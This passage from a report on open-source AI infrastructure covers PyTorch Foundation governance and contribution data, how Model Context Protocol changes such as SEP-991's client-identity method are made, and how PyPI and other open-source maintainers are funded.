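| Chip makers only | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| No known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Chip makers account for the whole increase among outside companies. After the move, their share rose by 9.4 percentage points more than the comparison group's, a statistically significant difference. Yue and Nagle describe the chip makers' rise as 47%, but their coefficients imply that the share roughly doubled. Cloud providers and companies that build applications did not become more active. The share of all outside companies combined rose by 3.1 points more than the comparison group's, which is not statistically significant.

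Meta's activity rose before the announcement and fell back sharply afterwards. Many of its experienced contributors made their last commit just before the handover. The apparent size of the fall depends on the starting point. The abstract of the study's 2024 draft, listed by Nagle (2024), describes the decrease as "significant", while the 2025 draft describes it as "small". Meta's retreat nearly cancelled out the gains elsewhere, so PyTorch gained few active contributors overall.

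ChatGPT came out two months after the handover, and the rush into AI that followed might have drawn in chip makers anyway. To test this, Yue and Nagle compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, which stayed with Google. Chip makers became more active relative to other companies on PyTorch but not on TensorFlow.

Yue and Nagle favour the explanation that chip makers had the most to fear from Meta. A chip maker has to write code that connects its own chips to PyTorch's internals, and that code would have lost its value if Meta had later dropped support for those chips. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which a company invests too little because someone else can later decide what the investment is worth. Companies that build applications had less to fear because they depend on commands that all PyTorch users share, which were unlikely to change much. NVIDIA was the one chip maker that became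 less active. Its GPUs were already so widely used that it had little reason to worry about losing support.

The charter complicates this explanation, because Meta held a majority of the board's votes for almost all of the year that Yue and Nagle measured after the move. Chip makers were not yet free of Meta's control, though they may have expected to be by the time their investments paid off. Meta's public commitment to share control may also have mattered more to them than the votes did.

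The study has other limits. Every PyTorch contributor experienced the change at the same time, so no comparison group was wholly unaffected. Commit counts are also an imprecise measure of work, since a commit can be a one-line correction or a major feature. The companies classed as non-chipmakers include Quansight, a consultancy with 3,703 commits in the period, far more than Microsoft or Amazon. Osborne and colleagues found that Meta paid Quansight to work on PyTorch, so Meta funded some of this "outside" work. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, though the foundation had no part in the analysis.

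### The foundation in 2026

The PyTorch Foundation has since grown from hosting one project to hosting six. In February 2026 it had 33 member organisations, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. Nine had joined since December, including Carnegie Mellon, Monash and Leicester universities, according to a foundation press release (PyTorch Foundation, 2026). Members now include rivals from several countries. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud sit on the technical advisory council alongside NVIDIA, AMD and Amazon Web Services.

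Companies now join as Platinum, Gold or Silver members. A Platinum member pays $350,000 a year, commits for two years and appoints one person to the board. Gold members pay $150,000 and get a board seat for every three companies. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on how many people they employ, and get one seat for every ten companies, up to three seats. The board still chooses which Gold and Silver nominees join it, but Gold members elect their own representatives to the technical advisory council.

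The foundation's leadership also changed in February. Mark Collier, who helped found OpenStack, became executive director and took over the finances, staff and membership. His predecessor, Matt White, became chief technology officer and now works with the technical advisory council and the hosted projects. Andrew Wafaa of the chip designer Arm chairs the governing board, and another Arm employee is vice-chair of the council.

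Soumith Chintala, who had led PyTorch at Meta, announced his departure in *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (2025), where he described his job as "one of the AI industry's most leveraged seats". The following May, the core maintainers met and elected Alban Desmaison to replace him as lead maintainer, as PyTorch's *Lead Core Maintainer Change* reports. The maintainers made the choice themselves, although the charter gives the board a four-fifths vote on "any removal or replacement" of the lead, which could be read to cover a voluntary handover like this one.

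### Whether paid seats buy influence

A board seat costs $350,000 a year, so companies appear to be able to pay for influence. Those that cannot afford a seat share a few representatives, whom the larger members help to choose, and individual users have no vote. A Platinum member gets a say over the budget and a vote on which projects join the council. It can also take part in work closed to outsiders. *CTO Keynote*, White's 2026 slides, lists the foundation's working groups and marks the one for test machines as for members. Whoever runs those machines affects which chips get reliable testing.

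The foundation has also blurred the line between business and technical decisions. When the cloud company Nebius became a Platinum member in October 2026, the PyTorch Foundation (2026) wrote that the board's policies cover "technical vision, and direction". The charter, however, makes the council responsible for the technical vision and keeps the board out of technical management. Nebius appointed the same executive to both the board and the council, so the separation means less for a Platinum member than the charter suggests.

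Defenders of the arrangement reply that the maintainers still control the code. When the PyTorch Foundation launched, Meta said that maintainers and contributors would continue to decide on releases, features and technical direction. AMD's experience supports this. The company has paid for a board seat since 2022, and Jeff Daily, a senior AMD engineer and its leading contributor to PyTorch, has contributed for more than five years and won a foundation award for his work. Yet according to the PyTorch Foundation's page on the council, he has not become a maintainer, so he does not have the right to approve changes.

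A company also doesn't seem to need a board seat to contribute heavily. Yue and Nagle found that first-board members Microsoft and Amazon did not contribute more after the handover. Chip makers without a seat on that board drove the increase in contributions. Apple, for example, became more active without joining.

But maintainers have employers too. By Yue and Nagle's count, Meta's staff made 71% of all commits to PyTorch from its release until 2024, employees of other companies made 18%, and everyone else made 11%. These figures cover only code, and a count of maintainers by employer would be more informative. PyTorch's public list of maintainers (PyTorch, 2019), last updated in April 2026, gives their names and the parts of the project they look after, but not their employers. Some core maintainers also have company roles. Joe Spisak is a product director at Meta. Piotr Bialecki manages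 NVIDIA's PyTorch team and represents NVIDIA on the technical advisory council.

Meta also had a practical advantage that the voting rules did not affect. Its products ran on the newest version of PyTorch's code, and Yue and Nagle reported that in July 2024 only Meta employees could merge changes into it. An outside company could persuade a maintainer that its change was good, but a Meta employee still had to merge it. This may have changed, since the 2026 list describes merging important changes as part of every maintainer's job.

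Employing maintainers seems to give a company more influence over PyTorch's code than a board seat does. The seat matters more for decisions about shared spending, such as on test machines, and about which other projects the foundation takes on. Although the charter can limit how a company votes, Meta decides what its engineers work on and how many stay on PyTorch. If Meta moved them to other work, the board could ask members for more money or people, but it could not make any member pay for replacements.

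## How shared standards for AI agents are changed

Forking the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does more damage than forking a program such as PyTorch, because it divides the tools agents can reach. MCP defines the messages between servers, which offer tools or data, and clients, the parts of AI applications that connect to them. If 20 clients and 10,000 servers all follow one version, any client can use any server. If half of each moved to an incompatible fork, each client would lose access to 5,000 servers, and developers who wanted to reach everyone would have to support both versions.

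Mistakes in a protocol also last longer, because maintainers can't easily withdraw a feature while other people's software relies on it. A proposal on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) site reports that companies running MCP at large scale described indefinite support for old versions as "corrosive tech debt". According to Real Python (2026), the project adopted a policy in 2026 that requires at least a year's notice before it removes a feature, or 90 days if the feature is an active security risk.

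### From Anthropic to a foundation

David Soria Parra pitched an open protocol to Justin Spahr-Summers, a colleague at Anthropic, in the summer of 2024, and they built the first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in a few months. In July 2025 the project announced written governance rules and a formal process for proposing changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) that December, so the foundation took on a project that already had rules and leaders. MCP is now a series of LF Projects, LLC, the same legal structure used for PyTorch.

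Block and OpenAI founded the AAIF with Anthropic, and each donated a project that needs much less coordination than MCP. Block's goose runs an AI agent on the user's computer, using a language model the user chooses, and connects it to tools through MCP. Goose needs less coordination because anyone who forks it still has a working agent.

Programmers use AGENTS.md, a file format that came from OpenAI, to tell coding agents where a project's code is, which commands to run and which files need special care. The Agentic AI Foundation reported that more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent tools had adopted it within four months of its release. The file is ordinary text with no required fields, so two agents can read it slightly differently without anything breaking.

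### What the foundation's members decide

Eight companies joined the AAIF as Platinum members at its launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their representatives and those of the cheaper membership tiers sit on the governing board, which sets the foundation's strategy. A Shopify executive, for example, joined the board in January 2026 to represent Gold members. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services became its chair the following month.

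The board also appointed a technical committee with one representative from each Platinum member. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) explained that the committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews applications. It meets every two weeks, and anyone can watch. Seven working groups draft proposals on problems that several projects share, such as how agents prove their identity or pay for things. Platinum and Gold members chair these groups, and companies in every membership tier can take part.

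The Agentic AI Foundation had 146 members by February 2026, including 97 that had just joined. Open Source For You's *57 Organisations Join Open Source Agentic AI Foundation* reported that the total reached 247 after a later round and that Gold membership cost $200,000. By October, the foundation had 305 members.

The number of projects grew from three to ten over the same period. The additions include agentgateway and Agent Router, which manage traffic between agents, models and tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google created for communication between agents. Four more projects joined in October, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026). OpenAI contributed one of them, Open Responses, a common format for exchanging requests and replies with different companies' models. The foundation has also created a "sandbox" stage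 for young projects, when it is easier to change how they are run.

### How a change gets into MCP

MCP's maintainers, rather than the foundation's technical committee, vote on changes to the protocol. Small corrections go through ordinary review, but a new feature, an incompatible change or anything controversial needs a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a document that describes the design and the reasons for it.

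Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, anyone can bring an idea for a change to the MCP working group for the relevant area. These groups are separate from the foundation's seven groups, and people can join them without their employers paying for membership. The author has to build a working prototype and persuade the group to sponsor the proposal. If no sponsor comes forward within 180 days, the proposal becomes dormant, but the author can revive it by finding one later.

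The sponsor then puts the proposal before the core maintainers, who meet every two weeks and can accept it, reject it or send it back with comments. They consider whether the prototype works, how much the change would help, whether the community supports it and whether it fits the roadmap. They also manage the roadmap, and proposals outside its priorities wait longer and must meet a higher standard. An outsider can propose anything, but the core maintainers influence which ideas get attention well before they vote. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision.

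After a proposal is accepted, its author writes the exact text for the specification and completes a reference implementation, a working example of the change. If the change affects messages that another program can observe, someone must also write a conformance test. Specifications use MUST for requirements and SHOULD for strong recommendations. The project matches each such statement to an automatic check, or records why no check is possible. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced these tests, not meeting a SHOULD statement produces a warning rather than a failure. The reference implementation has to pass before the proposal can become final.

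Most developers use a new version through the official software development kits (SDKs), libraries that handle MCP messages for them. An SDK must pass every conformance test to earn the top rating, "Tier 1". The Ruby SDK did so in October 2026, according to Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* (2026). The proposal process doesn't require companies to test their own products this way.

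The Model Context Protocol project plans to release a new version every March and September, starting on March 30, 2027. Maintainers stop accepting new features two and a half months before a release. Test versions of the Tier 1 SDKs come out a month later. In the final month, only critical security fixes and corrections to serious faults can go in, and the core maintainers have to vote on each one. A proposal that misses the deadline waits for the next release.

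### Identifying an unknown program

SEP-991 dealt with a security problem that arises because MCP connects programs whose developers don't know of each other. For logins, MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account on another service without sharing a password. The service has to identify the program requesting access. Developers normally register their program with each service in advance, but the developer of an MCP client can't register with servers that don't exist yet.

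MCP already let a client register itself when it connected. The server had to trust the name the client gave and the address it supplied for receiving the login code, and had to keep a record of each registration. In *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)*, the code-hosting company GitLab considered the case of more than a million copies of client programs, each leaving a permanent record on its servers.

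In July 2025 Paul Carleton of Anthropic and Aaron Parecki, a specialist in OAuth, proposed a different method. Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, have the client's developer publish a short file on a website and use the file's web address as the client's identity. The file gives the client's name and lists the addresses that may receive login codes. A connection then works like this:

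1. The client gives the server the web address of its file.
2. The server fetches the file and checks that the address for the login code is on the list.
3. The server shows the user the client's name and asks for approval.
4. If the user agrees, the server sends the code to the approved address.

An attacker can't add an address to the list without controlling the developer's website. Each server can accept any client or only those from websites it trusts.

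The method does not fully prevent impersonation of clients that run on the user's own computer. A malicious program there can present a genuine client's file, listen at the same local address and intercept the code when the user approves. The server still receives the correct file, and the user sees the correct name. Carleton and Parecki acknowledged this danger, which the older method shares, and left a full solution for later. Their proposal recommends that servers show an extra warning for clients that run only on the user's computer.

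The new method entered the specification on November 25, 2025, twenty weeks after the proposal. The older methods remained available, so existing clients kept working. SEP-991 went through a lighter process than a proposal would today. Its record lists no sponsor, the rule requiring conformance tests came in 2026, and developers had 14 days to test the whole release.

### Two rivals, one design

OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, but they worked together on MCP Apps, the protocol's first official extension. It lets a tool display an interactive panel, such as a form, chart or map, inside a conversation. The extension drew on MCP-UI, an earlier project with the same purpose by the developers Ido Salomon and Liad Yosef, and on OpenAI's kit for making apps inside ChatGPT. Developers can now build one panel that works in ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code.

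Nalley credits the foundation's neutral governance with making this collaboration possible, but the dates suggest it played a smaller role. The Model Context Protocol's index of proposals dates MCP Apps to November 21, 2025, eighteen days before the foundation launched, although the companies were probably already discussing the donation by then. The two companies also had a commercial reason to agree, since developers are more likely to build a panel if it works in both products.

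MCP Apps was an easier case than a change to the core protocol because it is an optional extension. A client that doesn't support its panels can still use MCP, so the design could succeed without every company's agreement.

### Slower ways to make a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's basic standards, has no members and lets anyone join its mailing lists for free. Its working groups aim for "rough consensus", which they can reach even if some people still disagree. The chair judges whether the group has properly considered each serious objection instead of counting votes, so a company can't win simply by sending more employees. A separate steering group reviews the result before publication.

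The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works through national standards bodies, one per country, and experts usually take part through them. Some countries charge companies to join the relevant committees. A draft standard needs the support of two-thirds of the countries participating in the work, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it.

| | MCP | IETF | ISO |
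|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part? | Anyone, without paying | Anyone, without paying to join mailing lists | Mainly experts from national bodies |
| Who decides? | Core maintainers vote; lead maintainers can veto | Chairs judge rough consensus; a steering group approves | National bodies vote |
| How long does it take? | Twenty weeks for SEP-991 | Often several years | Usually about three years |
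| What must patent holders do? | Contributors license relevant patents free of charge | Participants disclose relevant patents they know of | Holders state whether they will license patents, free or on reasonable terms |

SEP-991 allows a direct comparison of how quickly MCP and the IETF work, because it adopted a design that Parecki had also taken to the IETF. IETF's *Client ID Document* (2024) is a July 2024 version of the design, and IETF's *CIMD* (2026) shows that the design was still a draft two years later, eight months after MCP had released it. But MCP saved time by using the IETF's work, and the IETF has to consider every use of OAuth. MCP also took a risk by moving first. Carleton and Parecki warned that the draft could change or contain undiscovered flaws, and said they intended to follow later versions.

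Changes to MCP have become slower as more people depend on it. Its biggest revision made the protocol "stateless", so a server no longer has to remember a client's earlier messages and any machine in a data centre can answer any request. The idea dates from June 2025 and reached users in July 2026. Maintainers froze the text for testing on May 21 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). That left nearly ten weeks before release, compared with two for the November version.

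Patent rules matter because a company could help write a standard and then demand payment from everyone who uses it. MCP's contributors work under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users free use of any patents a contributor holds that the contribution necessarily infringes. The IETF and ISO allow patent holders to charge, so MCP offers more protection in this respect. But the licence binds only contributors, so a company that has never contributed could still charge for a relevant patent. The licence was also written mainly for software, so it may not protect a developer who writes an entirely new program from the specification.

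### Who has the last word

Large companies hold all the seats on the foundation's technical committee, which raises the same objection as with PyTorch, that membership buys influence. A Platinum seat buys little direct power over MCP, but it gives a company a vote on which projects the foundation admits. A start-up with a rival protocol would have to apply to a committee where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have their own protocols or formats to protect.

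Another concern is who controls MCP. Its two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work for Anthropic, according to Nalley and Builder Daily's *MCP expands maintainer team* (2026). Under the Model Context Protocol contributor rules, lead maintainers hold their role for life, and if one leaves, the other chooses the successor. The lead maintainers also appoint and remove core maintainers, and only they can propose changes to the governance rules.

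Such changes need approval from LF Projects, LLC and two-thirds of the core maintainers. That is six of eight votes, counting the two leads, so the leads need support from at least four others. However, the leads could remove core maintainers who disagreed with them. PyTorch's board can replace its lead maintainer by a four-fifths vote. MCP's rules contain no equivalent, but they allow the project to revoke any role for misconduct or long inactivity. Python, one of the projects on which MCP modelled its structure, gave up having a leader for life after its founder stepped down in 2018, and its core developers now elect a steering council.

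Defenders can point out that under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, seats belong to individuals, not companies, so Anthropic has no right to fill a vacancy. The six other core maintainers include Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services and Nick Cooper of OpenAI. Builder Daily called Liguori's appointment in April 2026 a "meaningful neutrality signal". Under the rules, lead maintainers should also explain their reasoning publicly and step in only when a governance decision is contested or the core maintainers can't agree. A small group with the final say may also keep the protocol simpler than a committee of competitors would, since each competitor has features it wants to add.

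These are good reasons to expect restraint, but the veto remains. The strongest limit on it is probably the size of the companies that use MCP. If Anthropic's employees used their powers to favour Claude, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could together adopt a fork and bring many clients and servers with them. A small developer could not make this threat and would have to follow whichever version the large companies chose.

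## Who pays for upkeep

If open source didn't exist, companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now, according to *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School. The Linux Foundation sponsored the research. *Questioning the value of open source software*, a critique of the paper, quotes Nagle's explanation of its two main figures: rewriting all the most widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion, and the total would be $8.8 trillion if each company had to rewrite every package it uses.

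The researchers used the number of lines of code in each package to estimate how many hours it would take to write from scratch, then multiplied the hours by typical wages, as irvingwb (2024) explains in *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software*. Depending on the assumptions, the lower figure is between $1.2 billion and $6.2 billion. To find out who uses what, the researchers combined a census of open-source code inside companies' products with data on the software behind companies' websites, according to The Decoder's *Study open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*.

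If a package would cost $100,000 to write and 2,000 companies use it, it adds $100,000 to the lower figure and $200 million to the higher one. In practice, the companies would share one package, buy a commercial product or do without rather than each write their own, so they would never actually spend the $8.8 trillion.

Both figures measure the cost of writing code once, not how much money a steward needs for upkeep, which recurs every year and has little to do with a package's length. A short library that gets frequent security reports can take more work than a long one that needs no changes. The estimates also leave out the servers that deliver the code and the people who answer users' questions.

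Volunteers do much of this work. *O$$ Security* (Meyers and Brackett, 2024), a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, cites a 2023 survey in which almost 60% of maintainers had quit a project or considered quitting. The survey came from Tidelift, which collects money from businesses and pays maintainers, so the company had a commercial interest in the problem.

### Membership fees and salaries

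Membership fees are the main way companies jointly fund a foundation's projects. The Linux Foundation charges the PyTorch Foundation a percentage of what it raises to cover accounting, membership records and staff administration. The charge comes to 7% on $3 million a year and would be 6.3% on $10 million.

A fund that raised $3 million would have $2.79 million to spend after charges. If a Platinum member paying $350,000 a year then left, the fund would lose nearly 12% of that amount, or $329,000 after the 6% charge on income above $1 million. Under the 2025 charter from the Linux Foundation, a member could leave on ten business days' notice, though it would still owe any unpaid fees. The board may not commit to spending more than it has raised. It can carry unspent money into the next year, which gives it some protection, but an industry downturn could lead several members to cut their fees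 at once.

Companies also pay for upkeep by employing maintainers, as Meta does for PyTorch. This probably matters more to PyTorch than fees do, since a Platinum fee would cover only one or two experienced engineers. But such employment lasts only as long as the employer wants it to. PyPI once relied on this kind of support. Donald Stufft, who maintained PyPI and the installation tool pip, worked on both full-time at the computer maker HP. The podcast Talk Python describes his experience as one of "volatility", and he has since argued for steadier funding.

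### The Python Software Foundation's finances

The Python Software Foundation runs PyPI on a small budget and a great deal of donated service. Willison (2025), who sits on the foundation's board, wrote in *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal* that its whole annual budget is less than $6 million. That budget also has to cover support for the Python language, a conference and grants to local groups.

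The Python Software Foundation (PSF) used to make a surplus on its conference, PyCon US, which helped pay for its other work. The conference lost money in 2024, and the foundation expected another loss in 2025. Grants rose from $677,000 in 2023 to $952,000 in 2024, and the foundation's assets fell from $5.5 million to $4.3 million, about nine months' spending. By the middle of 2025 it had awarded close to 80% of that year's grant budget, and in August it paused the grants programme. In *The PSF has paused our Grants Program* (2025), the foundation described the AI sector, which relies heavily on Python, as a "mostly untapped" source of money.

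Fastly donates service worth about $4.5 million a year to the Python Software Foundation, according to the foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for June 10, 2026* (2026). That is at least three-quarters of the foundation's cash budget. Fastly signed a five-year agreement in 2024, while Amazon Web Services has decided each year since 2018 whether to renew its hosting credits. If Amazon stopped renewing them, PyPI would have to make an emergency move to another provider or pay tens of thousands of dollars a month.

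Free servers leave the foundation more money for staff, but it still has to hire them. During the 2026 conference, its director of engineering was the only person on call, and PyPI faults woke him at night. He had already tried to hire an infrastructure engineer. The search drew about 230 applications and produced four finalists, but each one either declined or was a poor fit, so the search began again.

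Individual donors cannot fill a gap of this size. A participant in the Python forum discussion *"Connecting the Dots", a new blog post from the PSF* noted that a recent influx of $135,000 in contributions came to only a few percent of the Python Software Foundation's budget. The foundation's year-end appeal has a goal of $167,000 (Python Software Foundation, *PSF Fundraiser campaign for 2026*, 2026).

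### Grants and their conditions

In 2025 the Python Software Foundation turned down a $1.5 million grant that would have been one of its largest sources of income. It had applied to the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, for money to improve the security of Python packages. The agency recommended the project for funding, as it does for only 36% of first-time applications, according to heise online's *Python Software Foundation*. But the grant agreement would have required the foundation to promise not to "operate any programs that advance or promote DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

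The promise would have covered everything the foundation did, including work the grant did not pay for. The foundation withdrew its application because its stated mission includes supporting a diverse and international community of programmers, giving up money equal to at least a quarter of a year's budget. A steward with smaller reserves might have had to make the promise.

Less than three months later, Anthropic offered the same sum, a gift of $1.5 million over two years, or about an eighth of the foundation's budget each year. The Python Software Foundation (2026) plans to spend part of it on tools that automatically check every package uploaded to PyPI, whereas the existing process mostly responds to reports. The rest will support core work, including grants, servers and developers of the language itself.

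In May 2026 NVIDIA was also considering paying for engineering work on PyPI. The foundation's staff met the company that month to discuss features including package names reserved for particular organisations and private or curated indexes. These features could help many companies, but they are also what a large commercial publisher of packages would want. Paying customers may end up setting the priorities of a foundation that depends on such contracts, even if none of them asks for control.

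Earlier grants to PyPI mostly paid for improvements with a clear end. The Open Technology Fund gave $80,000 in 2019 for work that included accessibility and translation, and Facebook Research gave $100,000 for security features. According to PyPI, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and Mozilla together gave $407,000 to overhaul pip. Donors can more easily see that a new feature works than that someone answered last month's support requests, but each new feature also adds to what the permanent staff must maintain.

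A grant can pay for ongoing work if another funder takes over when the grant ends. In 2023 Amazon Web Services gave $144,000 to create a safety and security engineer position at PyPI. Alpha-Omega, a security programme within the Linux Foundation, now funds the position. PyPI says the position has allowed it to remove malicious packages within hours, rather than whenever a volunteer had time.

### Public money for maintainers

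Some governments pay maintainers directly. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency runs a fellowship whose first group had six people. One of them, a Python developer, reported having more free time for the Python community and for life outside it (hugovk, in *I'm delighted to rejoin the Sovereign Tech Fellowship*). The developer also listed 901 proposed code changes from the period. A fellowship suits work that no company has a particular reason to sponsor, but six places support few maintainers, and fellows depend on the programme's renewal.

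Scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, has both public and private funding. Inria, the French national research institute for computing, has long employed some of its developers, and companies have also sponsored it. *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2025) used it as a case study of how the two kinds of funding sustain a community-led project that no company owns. The combination suits scikit-learn because each source has different weaknesses. A research institute can support work with no immediate commercial use, though its budget depends on government policy. Sponsors can respond faster to users' needs but may leave when their own plans change. With both, the maintainers can lose one source and keep working while they look for another. They also have to satisfy two sets of funders, which takes time away from the code.

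### Security grants from the AI companies

In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI together gave $12.5 million for open-source security. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), both part of the Linux Foundation, manage the money. The Linux Foundation said in its announcement that AI tools were finding flaws faster than maintainers could deal with them. Several donors sell the AI models that find these flaws, so they are partly paying to relieve a burden their own products add to.

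The $12.5 million is large by the standards of the field. OpenSSF invested $5.8 million in 14 critical projects in 2025, an average of about $414,000 each, according to its annual report (OpenSSF (2026)). But Alpha-Omega's co-founder said it hoped to bring AI security help to "hundreds of thousands" of projects, and $12.5 million divided among even 100,000 would come to $125 each. The money can therefore reach that many projects only through shared tools, and someone still has to write the repairs after a tool sorts the security reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, said in the same announcement that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem, though he welcomed OpenSSF's practical help.

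### Charging the heaviest users

The organisations that run package registries want regular income from the companies that use the registries most. After their open letter of September 2025, several formed the Sustaining Package Registries Working Group under the Linux Foundation. The Rust Foundation (2026), a founding member, announced the group in May. OpenSSF now says that commercial users should take part "as paying customers".

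In September 2026, companies including GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sonatype pledged more financial support for public package registries. Woollacott (2026), in *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries*, reported that downloads were growing by 30% to 50% a year. Even at the lower rate, they would double in less than three years. OpenSSF expected the number of new package versions to increase three to five times as maintainers fix flaws discovered by AI. GitHub and Sonatype have a direct interest in the outcome because GitHub supports npm and Sonatype supports Maven Central.

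PyPI has promised that ordinary publishing and installing will always be free. It plans to earn money from companies, which can already pay for organisation accounts. It is also offering them service agreements with faster support and room for larger projects, and is considering limits on how much the heaviest users can download.

Charges are the only source of funding that ties income to use. If AI agents doubled the number of downloads, a usage charge would bring in more money, while a donor's gift would stay the same size. But paying customers expect something in return. The Python Software Foundation's June minutes record a warning that its draft service agreements could be read as an obligation to support anything related to PyPI. The foundation was also looking into whether it would owe tax on income from organisation accounts. A badly drafted contract could give a staff of a few people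 more work than the income would cover.

Limits on downloads also reduce waste, which makes up much of the traffic. Automated build systems often fetch the same package again on every run when they could keep a copy. PyPI says the usual remedy is about six lines of configuration, and it lists this ahead of money among the ways companies can help. A charge would give companies a reason to make the change. However, it would have to apply only above a usage threshold high enough to spare students, volunteers and small firms, or it would undo the openness that made the registry useful.

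### Living off investments

An endowment is money that an organisation invests permanently, spending only part of the return. It protects a steward from sponsors' yearly decisions. The Open Source Endowment aims to provide this protection for open source. Its executive director, Jonathan Starr, led a discussion called "Is Open Source Dying?" at a 2026 conference, according to the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026).

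An endowment is difficult to set up because it needs so much money at the start. If it spends 4% of its assets a year, it needs $18.75 million to provide the $750,000 a year that Anthropic is giving the Python Software Foundation. Replacing Fastly's donated service would take another $112.5 million. A donor with $1 million could pay for several engineers this year or provide $40,000 a year indefinitely. Maintainers are short of help now, so many donors will reasonably prefer to pay for the engineers. An endowment makes more sense for a few permanent jobs, such as PyPI's security engineer, than for the whole cost of a registry.

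### Whether funding makes software safer

In a study for the Atlantic Council, Meyers and Brackett tested whether funded projects follow better security practices. They took the 1,000 most popular packages on PyPI and the 1,000 most popular on npm, the JavaScript registry. One program searched for signs of funding from six sources, including Tidelift, the fundraising site Open Collective and GitHub Sponsors, which lets people pay an organisation or an individual developer. Another program, OpenSSF's Scorecard, scored each project from zero to ten on its security practices, such as automatically testing changes and fixing known flaws.

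| Source of funding | Average score, Python | Average score, npm |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 5.17 | 4.30 |
| Any of the six | 5.58 | 4.26 |
| GitHub Sponsors, to an organisation | 6.01 | 5.68 |
| GitHub Sponsors, to an individual | 5.52 | 4.31 |
| Tidelift | 6.55 | 4.34 |
| Open Collective | 6.36 | 5.42 |

Among Python packages, every kind of funding in the table was associated with a significantly higher score. Among npm packages, only Open Collective funding and sponsorship of organisations were. The npm figures are also inconsistent, unlike the Python ones. A separate breakdown by number of funders gives unfunded npm packages an average of 4.21 and implies about 4.47 for funded ones, which would mean that funded packages score slightly higher on average.

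Meyers and Brackett describe their evidence as moderate, mainly because it comes from a single point in time. A project may attract money because it is already well run, since active maintainers can apply for funding as well as review code and repair flaws. The study also recorded only whether a project had a source of funding, so a few dollars a month counted the same as a full salary. Company salaries did not count, so some "unfunded" packages may have had paid staff.

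Scores can also rise because a funder asks for specific things that Scorecard measures. Tidelift requires a written security policy, and the npm projects it funds scored 6.5 points higher than unfunded ones on Scorecard's security-policy check. Their overall average was almost the same as that of unfunded projects.

In its own study, Tidelift paid 26 projects to improve their Scorecard results and tracked them for twenty months, which helps to show whether the money came before the improvement. Their scores rose steadily, while those of a comparison group stayed level or fell. Meyers and Brackett point out that the group was small and the method unclear. More than half of the maintainers were neutral about continuing the work without payment or thought it unlikely. This suggests that paying maintainers can get them to adopt specific practices, and that some of those practices might lapse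 when the payment stops.

The purpose of better practices is safer software. *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) compared Scorecard results with outcomes, including the number of unrepaired flaws and how long projects took to deal with flaws in the code they depend on. The study began with 146,000 npm packages, but 85% of them had no data on repair times, the measure that matters most to users. It did not examine funding.

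Funders' later reports have the same weakness. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) describes giving 67 projects $670,000, an average of $10,000 each, along with security support. It reports that 99% finished the programme with its core security features switched on. That is a reasonable return if few had them on before, but the figure does not show how many would have switched them on anyway. Meyers and Brackett judged a randomised trial too expensive and complicated for their study. A funder with more suitable applicants than places could run one more cheaply by choosing among them by lottery and then tracking both those selected and those turned down.

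## How AI coding tools affect the people who maintain open source

Many maintainers receive no salary or grant for their work. Their reward comes from contact with users, some of whom become customers, offer them jobs or start contributing code. AI coding tools reduce this contact, because a programmer who builds software by telling an AI agent what it should do, a practice called "vibe coding", may never learn which packages the agent used. But the tools also make code easier to write, including for maintainers. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic model to work out which effect is stronger.

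### How the model works

In the model, developers and users make their choices in this order:

1. A developer pays to design, build and test a package without knowing how good it will be.
2. The developer learns the package's quality. Most are mediocre and a few are very good.
3. The developer decides whether to share it. Sharing has its own cost, which covers packaging, documentation and upkeep, so it makes sense only if the package will attract enough users.
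4. Each user picks a package. Better ones attract more people, but users' needs differ.
5. The user either works with the package directly, perhaps reading its documentation or contacting its maintainer, or uses it through an AI agent.

Developers keep starting projects until the expected reward is only just worth the effort. They also build on existing packages, so having more good shared software makes new software easier to write.

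The model measures users' welfare, the benefit a typical user can expect, as U = q̄ · u · m^(1/σ), where:

- U is welfare.
- q̄ is the average quality of shared packages.
- u is how much users can get out of a package of a given quality. It equals 1 without AI and rises as AI tools improve.
- m is the number of shared packages.
- σ (sigma) is how easily one package can replace another. The higher it is, the less users lose when some packages disappear.

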